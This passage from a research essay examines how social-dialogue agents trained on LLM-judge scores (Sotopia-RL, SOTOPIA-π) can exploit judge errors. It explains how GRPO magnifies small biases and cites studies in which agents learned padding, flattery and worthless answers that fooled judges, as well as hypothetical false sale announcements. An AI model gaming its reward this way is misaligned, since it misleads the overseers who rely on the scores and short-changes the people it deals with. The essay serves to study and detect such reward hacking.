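Still, the size of the gain varies a lot, from 1.48 with GPT-4o to 0.17 with Claude. The paper appears to report two settings twice, with different scores each time. The full method scores 7.17 in the main results and 7.39 here with GPT-4o as partner, and 7.81 in one table and 7.75 in another with the cloned model as partner. If these are repeat runs, scores can differ by as much as 0.22 by chance, which is more than the gain with Claude. On the average of all seven dimensions, the full method did slightly worse than cloning when Claude was the partner, at 3.24 against 3.35.

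The goal-only agent did less well, scoring below the cloned model with two of the five partners, by 0.43 with DeepSeek and 0.08 with Qwen. Yet people had credited this agent's full gain when its partner was the cloned model. Some of its improvement may have been real in those conversations but specific to an easy opponent. People rated only conversations with the cloned model, so their ratings couldn't have shown this.

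It is unclear why the gain is smaller with Claude. Claude may concede less to persistent persuasion, or it may be cooperative enough that even the cloned agent does well. The full method's score drops to 6.71 with Claude, which points towards the first explanation. The cloned agent scores 6.54 with Claude, compared with 5.91 with GPT-4o, which points a little towards the second.

Yu and colleagues changed the judge while keeping the cloned model as partner, and changed the partner while keeping GPT-4o as judge, but they never changed both at once. Changing both would make the test harder to pass and closer to the conditions an agent meets after training.

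They also cite safety tests as evidence that the agent took no shortcuts. Given an ordinary system prompt, the trained agent was less likely than the cloned one to continue a text in a toxic way (0.50 against 0.78), and its accuracy on a set of moral questions stayed at 0.86. These results are reassuring about side effects, but they have little bearing on whether its goal scores are accurate, because a judge can still overrate a polite and harmless agent.

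### Longer replies and longer conversations

Training also changed how much the agents write.

| | Behaviour cloning | SOTOPIA-π method | Goal-only reward | Three-dimension reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per utterance | 37 | 36 | 52 | 77 |
| Turns per conversation | 14 | 11 | 19 | 20 |

Yu and colleagues present these figures as evidence of diversity. They were concerned that a trained agent might collapse into short, formulaic replies that end conversations early, and they interpret the longer utterances and higher turn counts as richer contributions and sustained engagement. The figures do rule out that collapse, but they measure only quantity, so an agent that said the same thing at twice the length would score better on both.

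Multiplying words per turn by the number of turns suggests that conversations with the full method contain nearly three times as much text as those with the cloned model. Length is therefore a possible confound, since it changed along with skill and could explain the higher scores. A longer reply has room for more reasons, reassurance and restatements of the goal, so a judge will find more signs of progress in it. The two added rewards may encourage longer replies, since pursuing the goal, building rapport and exchanging information usually takes more words than pursuing the goal alone.

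Utterances were almost 50% longer with the full method than with the goal-only agent, while the number of turns hardly changed. Between the same two agents, the judge's score rose by 0.60 and the human rating by 0.09. The longer utterances may help explain why the judge's score rose more.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. The goal-only agent's utterances were almost 50% longer than the SOTOPIA-π agent's and its conversations had far more turns, yet people credited it with as much improvement as the judge did. The SOTOPIA-π agent wrote the shortest utterances of all but still had a gap of 1.43. Some extra length probably helps, since a negotiator who gives reasons will often do better than one who only repeats a number.

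Both reinforcement learning agents also average more than 19 turns per conversation, so if Yu and colleagues kept SOTOPIA's usual limit of 20, nearly all of these conversations ran until the simulation cut them off. Some hard negotiations may need all 20 turns, but a buyer and seller who agree on a price at turn 8 have no reason to keep talking, and a person reading the transcript might find it odd that they do.

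The paper doesn't compare judge and human scores for conversations of similar length, so its results can't separate the effect of length from that of skill. If the gap between the full method and the goal-only agent disappeared in such a comparison, length would be the likely cause.

### A re-test by another group

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a separate group, tested Sotopia-RL in *SocialRL* as one of several baselines for their own method. Their judge works differently, giving each conversation only a yes or no for whether the agent clearly reached its goal. A yes requires a quotation in which the other participant confirms the outcome, and a polite remark without a concrete agreement counts as a failure.

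The agents, all built on Qwen2.5-7B, talked to four partners, from Qwen2.5-7B up to GPT-5.5. One benchmark consists of 259 held-out scenarios derived from SOTOPIA-π. The other, AgentSense, uses scenarios that come from film and television scripts and often involve more than two characters. The percentages are averages over the four partners.

| Benchmark | Before training | Behaviour cloning | Sotopia-RL | Gain of Sotopia-RL over cloning |
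|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π scenarios | 42.3% | 47.4% | 48.6% | 1.2 points |
| AgentSense | 58.4% | 61.8% | 64.1% | 2.3 points |

Sotopia-RL outperformed cloning on both benchmarks, and it also outperformed the two other earlier training methods in the comparison. But a gain of 1.2 percentage points amounts to about three more successes in 259 scenarios, and imitation had already produced a gain of 5.1 points on the same scenarios. The advantage over cloning again depended on the partner. On the SOTOPIA-π scenarios, Sotopia-RL scored 2.3 points higher than cloning with Qwen2.5-7B as the partner and 0.7 points higher with Qwen3-8B, but 0.9 points lower with the larger Qwen3.5-35B.

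The scales differ, so this can't be compared directly with the rise in GPT-4o's scores from 6.76 to 7.81, though it looks far less impressive. Suppose a buyer with a target of $454 used to settle at $560 and now settles at $480. A judge that grades from 0 to 10 should give the second deal a higher score, while a judge that grades only whether the buyer reached the target should fail both. The success rates are therefore consistent with Sotopia-RL's training having produced a good deal of partial progress that the stricter judge doesn't count. They are also consistent with pleasant conversations that lacked firm agreements, which GPT-4o might score higher but the stricter judge would not.

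The relationship scores are harder to reconcile. In Yu and colleagues' evaluation on the hard scenarios, the relationship score given by GPT-4o rose from 2.49 for the cloned agent to 3.41 for the full method, which isn't surprising because the agent was trained partly on relationship rewards. The judge in *SocialRL* rates how much the partner's attitude to the agent improved, on a scale from −1 to 1. It gave the cloned agent 0.292 and Sotopia-RL 0.260 on the SOTOPIA-π scenarios, and the two were nearly equal on AgentSense. The two measures differ somewhat, because SOTOPIA's relationship dimension also covers reputation, but an agent that had become better at building relationships should probably have shown some improvement on *SocialRL*'s measure too.

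The re-test is not decisive. Researchers who propose a new method have less incentive to get the best out of an old one, so Sotopia-RL may have performed below its potential. But the comparison between Sotopia-RL and behaviour cloning is fairer than the paper's headline comparison. The *SocialRL* agent was trained with a reward for final success that appears to come from the same kind of judge that later graded it, so its gains are open to the same doubts. Neither Sotopia-RL nor behaviour cloning was designed around that judge.

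The paper also compares the judge's goal verdicts with human ratings on 100 conversations and finds a correlation of 0.930. This is more reassuring for yes-or-no verdicts than it would be for scores from 0 to 10, because the correlation would be lower if the judge often passed conversations that humans rated as failures. But the paper reports only one correlation for all 100 conversations, so it doesn't show whether the judge was equally accurate for each agent.

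Yu and colleagues repeated the SOTOPIA-π method and reproduced the gap, but their results on its training gains were mixed. In the original study, adding self-reinforcement to cloning raised the judge's goal score on all 90 scenarios from 7.27 to 7.62. In the repetition, which used Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, the same step lowered that score from 7.80 to 7.36 and raised the score on the hard scenarios by only 0.08.

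## How does training turn a small judging error into a habit?

Training makes highly scored replies more likely, whatever the reason for the score. An agent can therefore learn to exploit a judge without planning to, as long as it occasionally produces a reply that the judge overrates.

### The loop

Suppose the judge in the phone sale gives slightly too much credit for warmth. About one in eight of the buyer's conversations is unusually warm, and warmth doesn't affect the price.

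1. The agent plays the same scenario eight times, and chance variation makes one conversation warmer than the rest.
2. The judge scores all eight and overrates the warm one.
3. The training algorithm makes the wording of the warm conversation more likely and the wording of the others less likely.
4. The agent plays again. Now perhaps two conversations in eight are warm, so the judge makes the same mistake twice.

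The judge itself hasn't changed, but more of the conversations are now of the kind it overrates.

Step 3 does not identify which part of a reply earned the score. GRPO gives every token (a word or part of a word) in a reply the same credit, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If a buyer compliments the seller in the same reply that wins a price cut, the compliment and the bargaining both become more likely.

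### Why half a point can count as much as two

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for training on mathematics. The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them, and converts each score into an *advantage*, which sets the direction and strength of the update:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's scores are. Suppose seven dialogues score 6 and one scores 8. The mean is 6.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.707, so the eighth dialogue has an advantage of 1.75 / 0.707, or about 2.47. The other seven each have an advantage of about −0.35.

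Now suppose the eighth dialogue scores 6.5 instead of 8. The mean falls to 6.0625 and the standard deviation to about 0.177, and 0.4375 / 0.177 is 2.47 again. If the dialogue deserved a 6 and the extra half point is a judging error, the error pushes the agent as hard as a real two-point gain would. (Another common formula for the standard deviation gives 2.65 instead of 2.47, but it also gives the same number in both cases.)

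This depends on the other seven dialogues being tied. If the eight dialogues deserve scores of 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the judge adds half a point to one of the 6s, that dialogue gets an advantage of only 0.33. Real differences in quality outweigh a small bias, so the bias matters most when the agent's attempts are equally good or bad.

Ties are probably common with a judge that gives whole numbers from 0 to 10. Because it can't give a 6.5, a judge with an average bias of half a point would give a 7 instead of a 6 about half the time. Ties can also become more common during training. *PAPO* (2026) rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model only for whether its final answers were correct, and the share of answers in completely tied groups rose from about 40% to 69%. The agent learns nothing from a completely tied group, because every advantage is zero. If a judge breaks such ties by rewarding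 warmth, the agent can learn only warmth from them.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage a small reward can do in this way. Agents carried out household tasks in a text environment, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. They also received a small bonus for getting better at predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus supplied most of the variation in reward, and the division magnified it to full strength. The agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. When the bonus was cut to a tenth of its size, final success rates were still 1% or below. Removing the division let the agents do as well as those that had no bonus. The bonus came from a fixed rule rather than a judge, but the arithmetic would be the same if a judge added half a point by mistake.

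The same effect may occur with language model judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* planted four biases in a judge, one at a time, on each of two datasets, for eight cases in all. In some of these cases, it varied the bonus for the biased feature from 0.3 to 1.0. Once an agent had found the feature, use of the feature spread at nearly the same speed regardless of the bonus. The paper attributes the speed to how hard the feature is to write. GRPO's division is another reason to expect the size of the bonus to matter little.

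Leaving out the division keeps the effect of a small error small. In the phone example, the advantages would be 1.75 for the two-point gain and 0.44 for the half-point error. The error would still push in the wrong direction, but only a quarter as hard as the gain. The drawback, according to the textbook, is that hard questions the model rarely answers correctly get less weight, and those may be valuable to learn from.

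The division limits penalties too. In a group of eight, every advantage stays between −2.47 and 2.47, however extreme the score. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to deter a trick with an enormous penalty. Suppose four of eight buyers announce a sale that never happened, and a check catches one of them and scores that conversation −100. Its advantage is −2.47. The other seven conversations get about 0.35 each, including the three whose false announcements went unnoticed.

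### Why the habit stays

Training's push toward a habit changes as more replies show it. The table assumes a group of eight equally good replies and a judge that gives the same undeserved bonus to each reply that shows the habit. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Replies with the habit | Advantage of each | Combined push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 3.74 |
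| 6 | 0.54 | 3.24 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

At first the habit is rare, so many groups don't contain it. When 1% of replies show it, only about 8% of groups include an example, but when 20% of replies show it, 83% of groups do. The combined push within a group is strongest when half the replies show the habit, and it disappears when all of them do.

Once almost every reply has the habit, the score no longer strengthens or weakens it. An occasional reply without it would score lower than the rest, so training would make that reply less likely. The judge's error is about the same in every conversation, so correlating its scores with human ratings won't reveal the error.

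A habit that comes in degrees, such as writing long replies, may not level off like this. In any group of eight, one reply is the longest, even if all eight are already long. A judge that slightly prefers length can therefore keep making replies longer until a length limit, a loss of quality or something else stops the growth. This could have contributed to the longer utterances of the agents Yu and colleagues trained, although their paper doesn't test it.

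### Which errors does an agent find?

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, and an agent can only learn to use the ones it stumbles on. *Exposure* combines the two things that have to happen:

exposure = how often the agent produces the behaviour × the judge's false-positive rate for it

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which flaw an agent exploits first. The agent, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Its only reward was a pass or fail from judges that compared its answers with a reference answer.

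The researchers studied 14 kinds of worthless answer, which contain no real mathematical work but which some judges accept. The agent almost never produced these by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by worthless ones. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and these percentages were rotated so that the same kind was common in one starting agent and rare in another. The researchers then measured how often each agent produced each kind and how often each judge accepted it.

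In 36 GRPO runs with seven judges, an agent exploited a flaw in 12. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6, and it was the agent's most frequent flaw in only 2. The false-positive rate was still a fairly good predictor of whether a flaw would be exploited at all, with a ROC-AUC of 0.937 against 0.974 for exposure, so exposure helped most in predicting which flaw the agent would exploit first.

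A flaw that fools the judge less often can still become the habit if the agent produces it more often, as one of six smaller follow-up runs shows. The agent produced one flaw in 2.6% of its answers, and the judge accepted it 69% of the time. It produced a second flaw in only 0.6% of its answers, but the judge accepted that one 86% of the time. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of undeserved rewards per step was about 4.6 for the first flaw and about 1.2 for the second. The agent began exploiting the first flaw at step 40.

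Use of the second flaw rose sharply at step 170, and it had replaced the first by the end of the run. Exposure describes the starting agent, so it predicts which flaw comes first but not what happens later. Once most answers in a group use the same trick, a different trick stands out only if the judge accepts it even more often. Fixing one flaw also gave limited protection. In two repeat runs, the researchers blocked the flaw that had originally become dominant, and the agent began exploiting another one only 10 to 20 steps later than before.

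A judge's general accuracy poorly predicted whether agents would exploit it. One judge was correct on 97.9% of a balanced set of the agent's ordinary answers, yet agents exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was correct on 93.3%, and agents exploited it in one of three runs. The more accurate judge was much easier to fool with worthless answers, which are rare in a normal accuracy test.

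Among the runs that started from an agent with planted flaws, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy problems. The advantage formula may explain the difference, because it gives a passing answer a larger advantage when fewer answers pass. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled passed only about a fifth of the answers on hard problems, so a worthless answer that passed got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they passed nearly two thirds, and the same answer got 0.7 to 0.8. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

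This small study covers one agent, one kind of task and flaws that the researchers planted. The 12 successful runs started from only three versions of the agent. In three control runs without planted flaws, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The result is good evidence that frequency and false-positive rate both matter, but it doesn't show how often exploitation would arise naturally.

### What this suggests for social goals

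None of the social studies so far measured exposure, so applying the idea to them is an inference. If it does apply, a social agent will probably first learn to exploit an ordinary habit that the judge slightly overrates.

Suppose a buyer falsely announces a sale in 1% of its conversations, and the judge believes it 60% of the time. The exposure is 0.6% of conversations. Suppose the buyer is also friendly and long-winded in 50% of its conversations, and the judge scores 10% of those higher than the bargaining deserves. That exposure is 5%, about eight times as high, although the judge is much worse at spotting the false announcement. These numbers are invented, but language models often give friendly and fairly long replies before any social training, and they presumably seldom tell brazen lies about the outcome.

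The planted-bias experiment supports this. One of the biases favoured phrases of blessing. The agent began exploiting it after 68 steps on medical questions, the fastest in the experiment, but never exploited it on a set of general instructions. The researchers suspect that such phrases were too rare in the general set for the agent to discover that they earned a higher score.

They also checked whether each favoured behaviour correlated with real success during the first 60 steps. Answers in which the agent praised itself were less likely to be good, and the agent took 460 and 478 steps to exploit that bias in the two datasets. In three other cases the favoured behaviour was about equally common in good and bad answers, and the agent took 68 to 116 steps to exploit the bias. This is a loose pattern based on only six cases, but if it holds, an agent would quickly exploit a bias towards friendliness.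 A friendly buyer often bargains well, so training that rewards good bargaining won't remove the friendliness.

The analogy is imperfect. A social judge gives partial credit, so a group of negotiations usually contains more real variation than a group of passes and fails, which dilutes small errors. The calculation must also account for the agent's other replies, because Lyu and colleagues found that a flaw spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the agent's average answer. In one run, the flaw they expected to dominate had a false-positive rate of 30%, but it did not spread because the judge already accepted 26% of all answers.

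Hard social scenarios may still be risky for the same reason as hard mathematics problems. In the phone sale, no price satisfies both sides. If all eight attempts end in a similar stalemate, the one that sounds most like progress may get the only high score in the group.

### Where errors enter in three set-ups

In the self-reinforcement stage of SOTOPIA-π, Wang and colleagues kept the two highest-scoring of every ten conversations and trained the agent to copy them. The judge's errors enter training once, when its scores determine which conversations are kept. As in GRPO, small errors can decide close cases. A conversation that barely qualifies then counts as much in training as an outstanding one.

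A single round of filtering limits how far a habit can spread. If the agent keeps a fifth of its conversations, a habit's share of the training data can be at most five times its original share. A false announcement that appears in 1% of conversations can reach 5%, while a friendly manner that appears in 20% could reach 100% if the judge always preferred it. Wang and colleagues designed their filter to work without repetition, after preliminary tests in which repeated filtering against a score threshold brought only marginal improvement. Repeating the process would remove the limit, because each round could increase the habit's share again.

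In reinforcement learning, the judge can score complete conversations throughout training, which gives the agent hundreds of chances to find an error in the scoring and build on it. This set-up has two safeguards. The judge scores the conversations the agent is producing now, so it has a chance to detect when they become strange. Its input also includes the partner's response, so a smooth line that makes a seller walk away should lower the agent's score.

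During training, Yu and colleagues replaced the judge with a distilled seven-billion-parameter reward model. This model adds its own errors to those already in the labels it was trained to imitate.

The reward model also has a harder task than the judge, because its input ends with the utterance it is scoring. Yu and colleagues trained the agent one utterance at a time to save computation, so the reward model scores a buyer's confident counteroffer, for example, before the seller has accepted or rejected it. It can learn only that such lines tended to appear in successful conversations. An agent could exploit this by writing lines that resemble a successful negotiator's.

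Even GPT-4o labeled utterances poorly when it saw only the preceding conversation. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, an agent trained on those labels got a goal score of 6.69, no better than the cloned model's 6.76. With labels based on the complete conversation, the score was 7.81. Because GPT-4o also judged this comparison, the result shows that the kind of label affects training, but not how much of the difference people would notice.

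The reward model's scores may also be poorly suited to GRPO. The model learns by minimising squared error, which favours predictions near the average when the outcome is uncertain. Its scores for eight candidate lines may therefore lie close together, and GRPO's division by their standard deviation would then magnify the small differences between them. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing this division improved the quality and variety of a model's writing when a learned reward model supplied the scores. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes reward hacking in image generation to the same magnification. Random errors should tend to cancel out over many groups, but the effect of a consistent preference for one style would accumulate.

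The reward model learned from conversations between GPT models, but the agent's utterances grew to about twice the length of those it had first learned to imitate. The reward model's predictions are less reliable for these longer utterances, and the original judge is no longer involved in training to correct them.

Each added stage can therefore introduce errors, but the human ratings don't show that the distilled reward model introduced more error than filtering. The gap between judge and human scores was almost the same for the agent that Yu and colleagues trained on predicted goal scores as for the one they trained by filtering. None of these studies had people rate the same agent trained under all three set-ups.

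## Do longer and more flattering replies earn higher scores?

Training on a judge's scores can make a model long-winded and over-accommodating. The clearest example is *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, in which Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman used a language model as the judge to train a small model on a task related to social goals, predicting what a person will say next in an everyday conversation. The judge's scores rose steadily, but in blind comparisons people never preferred the trained model's replies to the real human replies.

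### A judge that had the answer

The conversations came from DailyDialog, a collection of short written dialogues about subjects like work, school and leisure. Gandhi and colleagues split each dialogue at every turn, which gave them 76,052 training examples, each with the real next turn as its target. The model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, generated 16 candidate replies to each example and was trained on their scores with GRPO.

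The judge was also Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It compared each candidate with the real next turn and gave up to one point for matching its meaning and up to one for including all its information. The model wrote out its reasoning before replying in one version of the experiment and replied directly in the other.

The researchers also measured the log-probability that each model assigned to the real human replies. Values closer to zero mean that the model assigned the human's words a higher probability.

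| Training | Final judge reward (maximum 2) | Mean log-probability of human replies | Win rate against human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.50% |
| Judge reward, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | no wins |
| Judge reward, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | no wins |
| Imitation of human replies | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood of human replies, with reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

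The lower log-probabilities wouldn't prove reward hacking by themselves, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model on a few kinds of high-scoring reply, which makes other wordings less likely even when they are good. The human comparison is stronger evidence. Two annotators compared two possible next turns in a conversation, one from a person and one from a model, and chose the more appropriate one or declared a tie. The untrained model won more than a third of these comparisons, and the judge-trained models won none.

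Their replies were full of repeated affirmations, excessive politeness and tangents. Some even offered several alternative lines in parentheses. This could satisfy the judge because a reply with more material is more likely to include whatever the real person said. The rubric was partly responsible, since its completeness criterion checked for missing information but not surplus information. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and tried a reward based on length, but this introduced other hacks.

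The researchers found it hard to validate a judge for conversation. They compared judges with human annotations of four qualities on 50 samples. Even after extensive prompt engineering, the strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed only weakly with people on intention and style (correlations of about 0.35), so the researchers left both out of the reward. A judge that assessed style well might have penalised the rambling.

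Claude's scores for meaning and completeness correlated above 0.5 with people's scores. Claude was too expensive to use throughout training, so the researchers used Qwen, whose scores on these two qualities correlated above 0.5 with Claude's. This is weaker evidence that Qwen agrees with people than it may seem, because if both correlations were 0.5, the correlation between Qwen and people could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

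The most successful alternative used no judge. The model wrote some reasoning, *z*, about the conversation so far, *x*, and training rewarded reasoning that made the real human reply, *y*, more likely. The method relies on an inequality:

log *p*(*y* | *x*) ≥ average over *z* of log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Raising the right-hand side raises a lower bound on the probability of the human reply. Padding doesn't help, because the target is exactly what the person said. The resulting model won 49.75% of its comparisons, about what we'd expect if people couldn't choose between it and a real person. Ordinary imitation won 47.25%, but with 100 samples per model the difference is too small to mean much.

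This study is limited as evidence about social goals. It had only two annotators and a small judge, and the model had to predict a reply instead of achieving a goal. The likelihood method doesn't transfer easily either, since a buyer trained to say what people say would also learn their bargaining mistakes. But the model still learned to exploit the judge even though the judge had a correct answer to compare with, which judges of social goals lack.

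### Do judges like length itself?

The dialogue study doesn't separate length from politeness, repetition or surplus information. Controlled tests separate these features by changing one while keeping the content the same. Their results for length vary a lot between judges.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested judges on 50 pairs of answers in which one version was about 2.8 times as long as the other and an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. The bias score was the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With so few pairs, the scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible with no preference.

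Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, tested 15 judges on factual answers, after lengthening some of the answers with clauses that sounded authoritative but added no content. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content. But it penalised obvious filler, so it seems to have responded to apparent substance rather than length. The estimated preference for elaboration was 1.78 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned against elaboration, at −0.50. Stronger judges generally showed less bias, though these estimates are meaningful only relative to one another, and the one for Opus comes from a single pool of 30 answers.

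Both studies asked judges to choose between two answers, whereas a SOTOPIA judge scores one conversation at a time. A judge that gives elaboration an extra twentieth of a point could choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers every time, so a consistent preference may reflect only a small difference in score. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had judges score single answers from 1 to 10. A few added phrases raised Llama 3.1 8B's mean score by 0.04 to 0.32 points, depending on the benchmark. A sentence claiming that the answer had been carefully revised raised it by 0.41 to 1.15 points. Favourable cues raised GPT-4.1's scores by an average of only 0.02 points.

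That is reassuring about reported averages but less so about training, because GRPO can magnify a small error when the candidate replies are otherwise tied. There were also only a few added phrases, whereas a trained agent might double the length of everything it writes.

Outside controlled tests, part of judges' apparent bias toward longer answers may be justified, because longer answers often contain more useful material. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken conversations of several turns, reports a length preference of 17.3% for language model judges and 12.9% for people, a difference of only 4.4 points. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association practically disappeared once the analysis accounted for reference scores.

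Reward models can also be biased against longer replies. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five of them chose a correct answer over a wrong one to the same mathematics problem. The correct answer averaged 171 words in its concise form and 477 in its verbose form, and an unbiased model would choose it equally often in both forms. An older model did better when the correct answer was verbose, but several newer ones did worse, perhaps because their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length.

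An agent trained against one of those newer models might learn to be terse, so we can't assume that a reward model trained on social conversations favors longer replies or shorter ones. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o's scores as the labels for their reward model, and GPT-4o was neutral on length in Soumik's test. That is weak evidence against length alone explaining GPT-4o's generous scores.

### Flattery

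The evidence that judges overrate flattery is stronger. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions in which a user expresses an opinion, for example on whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. It compared a neutral answer to each question with a version that agreed excessively and praised the user. Three people voted on each pair. They preferred the flattering version about half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time.

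Rewriting an answer to make it more flattering can also change its style in other ways. The researchers therefore rewrote the flattering version to remove the flattery and used the result as the neutral version, so that both versions had been rewritten. They tested length in the same way, and the models chose the verbose version 60.1% of the time.

The judges in this experiment read praise addressed to someone else, as a SOTOPIA judge does when a buyer flatters a seller. In that respect the result should carry over, but the answers were single replies to questions. In a negotiation the judge also sees how the other side responds, so it might reward flattery less when it achieves nothing.

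Reward models again differed from judges. The four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, all trained on a large collection of preference data, chose flattering answers about as often as people did or slightly less. Fein and colleagues, however, found sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in the reward models they tested. They could reduce length bias by removing a single direction from the model's internal representation, but sycophancy was hard to reduce this way. They suggest that it is entangled with other features, including some that indicate real quality.

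Telling a judge to disapprove of flattery may not be enough. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between responses with guidance from Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The problem was visible because the reward model used a rubric, and the paper suggests forcing such weights to have the intended sign.

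Agents are also likely to flatter without any social training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which 11 models protected the user's self-image more than people did, by 45 percentage points on average. If judges of social goals also overrate flattery, agents would often produce replies that earn inflated scores, and could learn to exploit this early.

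### Correcting for length

If a judge prefers length, researchers can try to subtract the preference afterwards. The best-known method is the length-controlled win rate, which *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) describes with this formula:

P(target wins) = σ(α · tanh(Δℓ) + β · *d* + γ)

Here Δℓ is the standardised difference in length between the two answers, *d* is the difficulty of the instruction, and γ represents the target model's general advantage. σ converts the sum into a probability. Because tanh flattens out, each additional word matters less once the difference is already large. After fitting the formula to the judge's choices, researchers set Δℓ to zero to get the win rate the model would supposedly have if both answers were equally long. According to the paper, this takes about 400 items per comparison.

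Correcting for length can change which method ranks first. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that, in one comparison, a rival method had the higher raw win rate but the paper's own method led after length control.

But the correction depends on an assumption about why longer answers win. Suppose one buyer always writes long replies, another always writes short ones, and the judge prefers the first. The first buyer may be better, or the judge may like length, and the judge's choices would be identical in both cases. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove this for the standard model of pairwise judging, in which the judge's preference for answer *a* over answer *b* depends on

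θ*ₐ* − θ*_b* + *c*(*xₐ* − *x_b*)

where θ is quality, *x* is length and *c* is the judge's bias. If every unit of length adds one point to quality and *c* drops by one, the sum stays the same. In their experiments, increasing the number of comparisons 26 times added no information at all about *c*.

The usual correction assumes that quality and length are unrelated. Adjusting for length and formatting worked well where that was roughly true. On a set of answers designed to look better than they were, it raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human labels from 0.58 to 0.86, although the researchers used some of those labels to fit the adjustment. On a set of news summaries, where people rated longer ones higher, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries identified, from 0.52 to 0.43.

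Negotiation probably falls somewhere in between. Giving reasons takes words, so subtracting everything associated with length would also subtract some bargaining skill.

A narrower remedy is to penalise padding during training. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* includes a reward for avoiding repetition, and presents sample SOTOPIA conversations in which this reward reduces looping. It should discourage a buyer from repeating the same point, but it wouldn't discourage flattery that is worded differently each time.

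### Should warmth count?

Warmth is part of social skill, so a higher score for a warm agent isn't automatically a mistake. SOTOPIA credits warmth in the relationship score, which is separate from the goal score. If a charming buyer and a curt buyer each pay $500 for the phone, the charming buyer may deserve a better relationship score, but both should get the same goal score because their goal was only about the price.

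Warmth can also help to achieve the goal. Yu and colleagues argue that building rapport and keeping a conversation going are often crucial to success even when they don't advance the goal directly, so they reward relationship building in training. If friendliness persuades the seller to accept $470 instead of $500, the goal score should rise. The lower price already reflects the friendliness, so the judge doesn't need to give extra credit for it. Raising the goal score for warmth is an error when the warmth led to no progress towards the goal.

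Flattery through agreement is different from ordinary politeness. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a model can be polite without endorsing a false premise, and that an evaluator that looks at surface agreement may confuse the two. For example, a buyer can thank the seller for explaining the price without conceding anything, but saying that $650 is completely fair weakens the buyer's position. A judge that counts this remark as good rapport rewards a bargaining mistake.

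The distinction is harder to draw when the goal is emotional. If an agent's goal is to comfort a friend, warmth is how it makes progress, and the judge can't check a price to see whether it worked. The friend's response is better evidence than the agent's tone. A long, affectionate message that the friend ignores should earn less than a short one that leads her to talk about what happened. In some scenarios, the agent must get a good deal without damaging a friendship. Warmth then legitimately affects the goal score, but it shouldn't make up for a bad price.

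### A matched-pair test for the phone sale

A researcher can measure this error directly by giving the judge the same negotiation in two versions. In both, the seller starts at $650, the buyer raises its offer in the same steps, and they agree on $500. The seller's lines are word for word the same. In the short version, one of the buyer's turns is "I can do $470 today, in cash." In the padded version, it becomes:

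"That's such a thoughtful point about the warranty, and you've been wonderful to deal with. I want us both to be happy with this, so, keeping everything you've said in mind, I can do $470 today, in cash."

The buyer makes the same offer in both versions, using 7 words in the short one and 38 in the padded one. The seller responds in the same way and the price doesn't change, so both versions should get the same goal score. If the judge gives the short version a 5 and the padded version a 6, the extra point is an error.

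This design avoids the problem with length correction because both versions contain the same bargaining, so subtracting one score from the other cancels out quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues show that presenting the same content at two lengths lets researchers measure length bias in pairwise judging, which ordinary comparisons could not do.

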